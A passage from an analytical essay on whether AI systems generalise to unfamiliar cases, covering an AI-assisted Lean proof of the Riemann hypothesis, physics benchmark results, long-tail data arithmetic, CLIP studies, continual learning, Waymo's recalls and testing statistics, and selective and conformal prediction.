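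Developers may also have trained their models on games of this type. The foundation believes they did so, deliberately or not, with puzzles like those in its earlier tests. Keeping the private games unlike the public ones makes it harder to train for them, but a company can invent thousands of small games of its own. By November each private game was probably still new to the models, but they may already have trained on others of the same type.

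Despite these reservations, *ARC-AGI-3* provides the best evidence here that models can learn new tasks with about as much practice as people need. It is strong evidence against the claim that present methods can't do this, and weaker evidence against the claim that they fail unpredictably. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and was pleased that it kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

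### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). The true number of primes up to n should then differ from the expected number by no more than roughly √n. Up to a trillion, there are some 38 billion primes, and the margin is about a million. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and thousands of published results depend on it.

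On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He published it without a paper, as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

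A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The proof soon became much shorter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers could remove only about 8% of it by deleting unused code. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude, cutting it to about 76,000 lines. Jay roughly estimates that this equals fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics.

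The work started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a related result about curves over finite number systems. The method relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. According to Maier, the decisive idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits that idea to Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he says that he guided the work to the right analogy and that Claude then far outpaced him.

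### How Marcus reads the mathematics

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it shows much about general intelligence. An exceptional mathematician guided the work over months, and Lean could check every step, which is rarely possible outside mathematics. The work also drew on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, built by hundreds or thousands of people, which are of little use in biology, business or robotics. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a great achievement that led to little outside chess.

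He is right about the guidance in this case, though its importance is hard to measure. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) guessed that Alpöge's success came partly from skill with AI and partly from better models and more computing power. Other results depended less on one gifted person. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other in late November. This 1979 conjecture implies that no fast method of a certain algebraic kind can compute the permanent, a quantity that combines the entries of a table of numbers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which people without formal mathematical training prompted AI agents that then solved open problems.

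Mathlib accounts for less of the Riemann proof than Marcus suggests. The proof depends on Mathlib, but its original code was about seven times Mathlib's size. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of that code. The rest built the tools the argument needed, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. The proof also seems to contain a new technique, the chain of theta lifts, although Marcus wrote that he had heard of none. Mathematicians will need time to judge how new and how useful the technique is.

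The proof checker is the most important of Aaronson's points. With a checker, a model can make many mistakes along the way and still end with a proof that is certainly correct. Aaronson observed that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result certified by the checker Lean, while several results without a certificate had failed. So the reliability of these results comes largely from Lean, and a user who asks the same model for business advice doesn't get that protection. But a checker can only accept or reject, so the model still had to produce ideas and steps worth checking.

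Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, agrees with Marcus that AI does best on checkable problems, but he draws a more alarming conclusion. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, similarly thinks that mathematical ability has much in common with the skills needed to build better AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how many important problems are checkable.

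### Physics without a proof checker

Theoretical physics offers a test of Marcus's explanation, because no program can certify its calculations the way Lean certifies a proof. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each had a numerical answer that was hard to guess and easy to compare with the specialist's own. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

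They gave the problems to five AI agents without hints. Each agent attempted the set once with web search and once without, and could run its own calculations both times. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
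| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra with web search cost less than $3 per problem. The model at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but in each case the specialists found errors in their own solutions. Since the agents did each set only once, small differences in score mean little. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

The agents weren't told during the test whether an answer was right, so this success can't come from a checker that filtered out bad attempts. The result weakens Marcus's suggestion that the abilities behind the mathematics might have no use elsewhere. It also makes the comparison with Deep Blue less apt, because GPT-6 Astra solved these problems and played the ARC games, while Deep Blue could only play chess. But every question had a definite answer, and models may have become good at physics by training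 on other questions with definite answers. The test didn't measure how well models handle contracts or medical decisions, where people may disagree for years about what the right answer was.

Chandra and colleagues describe most of the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. One was to work out when a certain black hole's radiation begins to carry information back out. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions rather than four. Solving the new problem meant finding that paper, adapting its equations and writing a program to solve them, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

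Some agents failed this problem in the way Marcus would expect. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, treating the problem as the familiar one it resembled. The stronger models avoided that mistake, but Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar one elsewhere. It took starting values from a related paper although the question specified different ones. When it had no web search, and so no access to that paper, it got the problem right.

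The agents also did nearly as well without web search as with it, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Some specialists had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. Although the answers were probably new to the models, much of the material needed to reach them was already familiar.

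### New answers and new kinds of problem

A problem can be of a familiar kind even when its answer is new. In the addition table modulo 5, the sum 2 + 4 is missing, but anyone who has learned the rule can work it out. The physics problems are far harder examples of the same kind. They show that models can adapt known methods accurately, which is evidence against the idea that a language model only repeats its training data. They are evidence about the third premise only for questions close to published work, where the failure rate of the best models now looks low.

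The Riemann hypothesis was a familiar problem that nobody knew how to solve. Its proof may meet the standard of greater complexity, which requires a system to find solutions more complex than any in its training data. The original proof's 17.4 million lines don't establish this, because the standard counts the shortest solution and 76,000 lines were enough. Outsiders also don't know the length of the longest proof in Claude's training data. But the proof combined techniques from across number theory in a way no mathematician had managed in 167 years, so it is hard to maintain that present AI methods can't put familiar parts together in important new ways. The proof doesn't bear on the first two premises, because it required success on one precisely stated problem, not on a long tail of unexpected ones.

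The ARC games come closest to new kinds of problem, because the player has to discover what the task is. But each game has only a few controls and an exact winning condition, and nothing changes while the player thinks. People who start a new job have none of these advantages. They may have to decide which of several problems deserves attention, or notice that their manager has asked for the wrong thing.

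Physicists have to make such decisions too, and Chandra and colleagues found current agents weak at them. When agents proposed new research problems, they dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. They were also poor at replacing a problem that proved too hard with an easier one that was just as interesting. The physicists formed these impressions from experience and could not measure them, and other researchers may have found otherwise.

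The other half of the third premise concerns prediction, where even the successes give Marcus some support. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. A month earlier, according to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Marcus did no better, accusing an OpenAI employee in 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve it. In a forecast for a 40-day period, Claude gave the event a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

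Failures are just as hard to predict when companies publish only their successes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved an open mathematical problem. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's training or its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean in a field that suits it. The objection is fair, because 722 solutions would be a 72% success rate if the model had attempted 1,000 problems, but less than 1% if it had attempted 100,000. The proofs would be equally correct in both cases, but users would have much less reason to trust the model's answer to the next problem in the second.

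## Can more data remove the problem without solving it?

Failures on unfamiliar cases would matter little if models rarely met them. According to Patel's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), the leading AI companies are betting on something close to this. They hope that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of simulated settings, will be more or less an AGI. Nobody would then need a general solution to OOD generalisation, because training would have covered most of what users ask for and given the model problem-solving habits for the rest. The bet depends partly on how fast unfamiliar cases become rarer as the training data grow.

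### The arithmetic of the long tail

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner that memorises the right answer for every situation it meets and fails on every new one. If situation i turns up with probability p_i, the chance that the next case is new after n examples is

Σ_i p_i · (1 − p_i)^n

Each term is the probability that situation i is missing from all n examples and then occurs.

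Now rank the situations from commonest to rarest, and suppose that the frequency of the i-th falls as i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, the tenth situation is a hundredth as common as the first. After n examples, the learner has probably met most situations with a probability above 1/n and missed most of the others. The dividing line lies near situation number n^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies of everything rarer gives a chance of meeting something new that falls roughly as

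n^(−(1 − 1/a))

For a = 2, this is one over the square root of n, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. In Hutter's version of this case, about 0.9% of cases are still new after 10,000 examples and 0.09% after a million. A tenfold cut takes 1,000 times as much data for a = 1.5, and 100 billion times as much for a = 1.1. For word frequencies in ordinary text, a is close to 1.

A closed set of situations is very different. If there are only m situations, all equally common, the chance that the next one is new falls as e^(−n/m), where n is the number of examples already collected. With 1,000 situations, 10,000 examples reduce that chance to below one in 20,000. Collecting more data can therefore work very well for a cheque reader but not well enough for a general assistant. Even if only one request in a million presented a new situation, a service with a billion requests a day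 would meet a thousand new situations daily.

### Estimating how much is missing

Nobody knows the value of *a* for the situations that AI systems meet, but developers can estimate the chance of a new case without it. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of case seen exactly once, divided by the number of examples (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, 2018).

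Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 customer requests by kind, and 300 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind is 300/10,000, or 3%. This is because, if we set aside each request in turn, exactly 300 of them would have no other request of the same kind among the remaining 9,999.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proved that no method of estimating the missing mass can keep the percentage error small for every possible distribution. Good-Turing can fail when rare cases thin out very quickly, but given enough data it works for long tails of the kind described above. Ayed and colleagues show that its percentage error on these tails shrinks only about as n^(−1/(2a)), so for a = 2, cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times the data.

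Marcus's claim that nobody can predict failures needs qualifying, because a company may know that about 3% of next month's requests will be new, even if it doesn't know which ones. But someone has to decide when two requests count as the same kind, and the estimate is reliable only if next month's customers resemble this month's. It also counts new requests, not failures, and a model may handle many new requests correctly.

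### New cases made of old parts

Hutter calls the memorising learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, because it never generalises. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied what changes when cases share parts. They generated artificial strings with a simple grammar in which a category turns into a pair of symbols, each symbol turns into another pair, and so on.

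With three levels, 25 symbols at each level and 25 rules for each symbol, the grammar produces about 150 billion different strings. A model that only memorised strings would need to train on nearly all of them. If all the rules are equally common, a deep network needs on the order of 390,000 examples to learn to identify a string's category, because each rule appears in many strings.

The long-tail problem returns when some rules are rare. The error in naming the category eventually falls with the same exponent as for Hutter's memoriser, 1 − 1/a, where a now describes how quickly the rules become rarer. The network has to know every part of a string, because a single unknown part can change the category. Sharing parts saves an enormous amount of data at first, but each further tenfold cut in error still multiplies the data needed by the same factor.

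When the task is to predict the next token, the long-run rate at which average error falls with more data depends on the layers of the grammar, not on how rare some of its rules are. This is encouraging for language models, but a model with low average error can still give bad answers in rare cases.

### What CLIP learned from its data

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-documented case of broad training. It learned to match pictures with captions from the web, and classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits best. It was much more robust to natural distribution shifts than models trained only on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* attributes this robustness to the diversity of CLIP's training data.

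Near-copies of the test pictures in CLIP's huge training set can't fully explain why it generalises so well. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models of comparable accuracy.

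Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. The table groups the concepts by this count and gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one model design trained on four collections.

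| Training collection | Never | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pictures) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Within each collection, accuracy rises by a few points to a dozen or so for every tenfold increase in examples. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that these models need exponentially more data to improve steadily, and that they succeed on supposedly new concepts largely because they saw them in training. When the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, accuracy fell substantially, but the pattern remained.

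But the same figures also support the optimists. For concepts with no counted examples, accuracy was 4% with the smallest collection and 52% with the largest, which suggests that pictures of other things helped. The comparison is rough because the counting method misses some examples, and the concepts that never appear in 400 million pictures differ from those that never appear in three million.

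Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The largest original CLIP model got 76% on ImageNet and 45% on the rare concepts. The best of the 40 models they tested got 83% and 72%, so the gap shrank from about 30 points to about 12. Many of the rare concepts are species or aircraft types that people also confuse, so rarity probably explains only part of the remaining gap.

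Better data can also substitute for more data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer collections reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The ten tests were fairly easy, so the results show why pretraining now needs less computing power but provide little evidence about rare cases. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) attributes the data gains mainly to better filtering and better synthetic data, meaning training examples that software generates.

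### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting unseen text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o 127, a gap largely due to reinforcement learning.

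If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, developers still have to supply every skill through other data. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence for and against this premise. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models often catch up when allowed many attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. Raising that 1% to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already find the solution.

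Yuan and colleagues reported the opposite kind of result in the same year. They taught models two operations, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine operations through reinforcement learning, and the ability carried over to new settings.

Qu argues that both results are right because the models started with different abilities. If a model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. If it knows every step but rarely puts them together, it may learn a new combination. If it lacks a step, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that performed every step reliably did not improve, because none of their attempts solved the whole problem, so there was no success to reinforce. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to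 start improving.

If a model learned to combine skills, coverage would be much easier, because nobody would have to write training tasks for each of the roughly 500,000 pairs that a thousand skills form. But *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that skills a language model had learned separately could interfere with each other, even though each worked alone. Training the model to perform a failing combination sometimes damaged one of the original skills, though rehearsing the old skills helped preserve them. The study taught each skill through a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers added to the model's input, so other training methods may behave differently.

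Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to cover many situations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning on a task with a right-or-wrong check, by contrast, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information.

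### What training can't rehearse

In an essay on learning on the job, Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at programming, although software can check the result in both cases. One reason Patel gives is that programming is easier to "grind", because developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare their attempts. But Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that practised the same purchase. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and Patel expects AI to get good enough at programming to build them cheaply.

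Elections, court cases and new businesses are hard to simulate. Each attempt takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. A model can become good at such work only if practice on other tasks carries over or if it learns from very few attempts. Both are forms of generalisation, so the original problem remains even with broad training.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, described failure as AI becoming extremely good at everything people turn into a test or training environment while a gap persisted between those environments and the real world. Millidge considers this unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already carry over to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed that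 such a gap was the most likely technical obstacle. In Schulman's experience, each new model looks like AGI at first but seems "dumb after a month or so", once people have found its weak points.

### A world too big to store

The long-tail calculation depends on the frequencies of situations staying fixed, but products, laws and customers change. Suppose training covers every situation that exists when a model is finished, and equally common new situations then replace 1% of the existing ones each month. After a year, about 11% of the cases the model handles will be situations that training didn't cover.

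Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024 (cited in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It holds that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and they expect this to remain true however fast computers improve. An agent in such a world can't store everything worth knowing, even if it sees all of it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the agent has to choose well what to take in, keep and discard. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed argue that an agent must keep learning while in use because its picture of the world is always an approximation.

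They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because no simulator can match the world's complexity. That goes too far for training in general, since Patel credits synthetic data as one of the two main improvements behind recent gains in pretraining. The objection is more convincing for local knowledge, because no generator can supply the habits of a particular office if nobody has recorded them.

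The main opposing view is the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that different networks converge on the same model of reality as they grow. If that is true, a model with enough varied training might need little correction in the real world. CLIP's results on rarely seen concepts fit this possibility better than they fit pure memorisation. But even a perfect model of how offices work in general would not include local facts, such as who approves refunds in a particular office.

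### Learning without forgetting

Current models learn quickly from their context, the text they can consult while they work. If six months of experience fitted into the context, a model might not need to change its weights. But context takes up a lot of memory. Patel calculates that an older open model, Llama 3 70B, uses about 35 million times as much memory for each token in its context as its weights use for each token of training data. The model also loses what it learned this way when the session ends.

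Storing lessons in the weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting. All of a network's skills share the same weights, so changing them to teach it one firm's rules can damage what it knows about everything else. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and points to continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few little-used units. His claim is still a forecast. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, but they have yet to deliver them.

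Patel favours on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, developers train the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that has the whole session in its context. The original learns the useful lessons without memorising the transcript, and the small, targeted changes should leave most of its other skills intact. Products that learn in use are much more limited so far. The programming tool Cursor updates its code-completion model from over 400 million requests a day, but the model learns only which suggestions programmers accept.

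Interconnects, an AI newsletter, objected to an earlier version of Patel's argument, arguing that language models don't need to resemble people. That is a fair point about methods, since a model that looked up a firm's rules every morning might work as well as one that remembered them. But the model would still have to apply those rules to cases they don't mention.

### Would this be enough for AGI?

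Broad training combined with learning on the job could plausibly produce AGI even if no one has found a general solution to OOD generalisation. An AGI may fail at first as long as it can learn, so broad training would only have to make the system competent enough to start a job, and it would learn the rest from experience. A company could also pass on what one copy learned to millions of others, which no human workforce can do.

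Shared experience would not cover every rare case, however. If a is 2 and the number of users stays constant, a memoriser that has already learned from them for one year would need another 99 years to cut the share of cases that are new to it tenfold. To do better, the system would have to generalise from each new case. More data can therefore reduce how much AGI needs to generalise, but it can't remove the need.

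Patel now expects a different route. In the reply to objections, Patel says current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI research has many measurable goals, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Training would only have to make AI good at AI research, and AI could then invent a better way of learning. If that happened, more data would have helped solve the general problem rather than avoid it. The weak point is the choice of goals, because a system can improve at every game researchers measure and still learn slowly in an office.

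It is harder to establish that a model can be trusted if it keeps learning while in use, because each update can change how it behaves on cases it used to get right. If a hospital tested such a model in January, the results may not hold for the updated version it is using in March.

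## Can a system be trustworthy without generalising?

A hospital can freeze a model so that it doesn't change, and use it only for the kinds of patient on whom staff have tested it. Its performance on other patients then matters much less. A developer can also build a system that recognises unfamiliar cases and leaves them to someone else, or have a person or a program check each answer before anyone relies on it. Any of these methods might give users good reason to trust a system that does badly on unfamiliar cases.

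Under some definitions, a system can't be trustworthy without generalising. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as performing the intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under conditions such as distribution shift. This is a sensible requirement for a model that thousands of businesses will use in ways its developers can't foresee, but it is too strict for a narrow system such as the cheque reader.

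### Keeping to tested conditions

The best-documented example of restricted use is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which carries passengers without a driver. Its operational design domain is partly geographic. A map Waymo filed in California shows where in the north of the state the Department of Motor Vehicles lets it operate, including an extension approved in November 2025. The company can also exclude types of road or weather. Before it expands, it runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

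By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
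|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury in a collision with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo did these calculations itself, but the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The estimates for human drivers adjust for which parts of each city the cars use. They can't adjust for the time of day, and they cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

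Over that distance, the cars must have met many scenes that no training example closely matched. Waymo argues that they must have handled most of these scenes, because its crash rates would otherwise be higher. That is a fair inference, so a system has to generalise even in a restricted domain. But the restriction makes unfamiliar scenes rarer and less varied, so a limited ability to generalise may be enough.

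### How much testing can show

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases and that the cases are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that this chance was below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so statisticians take the value at which it equals 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

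After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

This rule requires an enormous amount of testing for rare disasters. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If we round that to one and treat each mile as a trial, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. It would have to drive 3 billion miles without a death to show that its rate was ten times lower. A single death would raise the 300 million miles to about 470 million.

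Waymo's total in June was below even the lowest of these figures, and the company says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It can report one on serious injuries because they are much more common. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a crash that causes a serious injury or death about once every five million miles.

The bound holds only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the trials and the same system handles them. Miles driven in Phoenix can't limit the failure rate on ice, nor can miles on city streets limit it on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that Waymo's cars and software change too often for firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If a new version counted as a new driver, 10 million miles without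 a death in that version would not rule out a death rate 30 times the human one.

Some of the evidence about an old version of a self-driving system applies to a new one, since the two share most of their software. How much applies is a matter of judgement. Waymo pools data from different versions because splitting it would leave too little in each group. Research on other car safety features commonly does the same. Waymo also evaluates each new version separately before release.

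Simulation can supply some of the rare events that test miles lack. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated replacing one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but many fatal crashes start with speeding or drunk driving, which a robotaxi avoids by design. Crashes between human drivers also don't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

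### Floods, cones and school buses

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Detecting an unusual situation therefore isn't enough for a system to fail safely, because it can still respond wrongly.

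Waymo narrowed its approved conditions of use the same day. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. A company that can narrow those conditions within hours has a safety advantage. But Waymo did so only after a car had driven into a flood, because until then nobody had seen the need to exclude such roads.

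Construction zones on freeways have been harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, installed new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June and began returning to freeways.

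The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo made another update, and three a few days later. But the DMV gives a date before the update, 5 November, for an incident in which three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, so it is unclear whether that update also failed. Another car tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic.

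On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still developing the fix and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. A second recall followed a collision at a junction where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer.

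Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop sign. Waymo said that it had updated every affected car by November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

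These recurring faults are better evidence for Marcus's argument than the single crash into an overturned trailer. School buses and cones are ordinary objects, and Waymo had already tried to correct both problems. A person who learns that cones close a lane rarely has to be taught again when the cones are arranged differently.

The cases also weaken the statistics because they are clustered. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven near San Francisco happened on another. Since every car runs much the same software, one gap in it can lead a whole fleet to make the same mistake at the same construction site. The trials are then not independent, so a long clean record supports a weaker bound on the failure rate than 3/n.

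The crash figures for city streets still give people good grounds to trust a Waymo car there more than an average human driver, but not on freeways. Restricting use worked in the sense that the regulator could stop freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running. Restrictions work best when an operator can recognise the excluded condition before a car meets it. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce, but a ban on driving near unexpected cones would require the car to recognise them.

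### Knowing when to abstain

Restrictions on use apply to whole classes of conditions. A system can also decide case by case whether to answer, which researchers call selective prediction. Developers usually set a threshold on the model's own confidence and send any case below it to a person.

Suppose a bank's cheque reader misreads 20 of every 1,000 cheques. If a clerk handles the 100 cheques with the lowest confidence scores, the machine may misread only two of the remaining 900, an error rate of about 0.2%.

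Now suppose that 100 of the next 1,000 cheques come from new customers who write the figure 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7. The reader is sure enough to accept 90 of these, but misreads 30 of them. On the 900 familiar cheques it performs as before, passing 90 to the clerk and misreading about two of the rest. In total it still accepts 900 cheques, but now misreads about 32 of them, or 3.6%. The clerk still receives 100 cheques, so the bank can't detect the change from the clerk's workload.

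Conformal prediction replaces the hand-picked threshold with one that carries a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one at least as often as the user has requested. To get 90%, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 handwritten digits that the model didn't train on and whose correct values are known.
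2. For each one, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct value. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new digit, list every value whose score would be 0.7 or less, meaning every value to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

A clearly written 3 might produce a list with only one value. If the model gives a digit a 0.55 probability of being a 7 and a 0.4 probability of being a 1, the list contains both, and the cheque reader can pass the cheque to the clerk.

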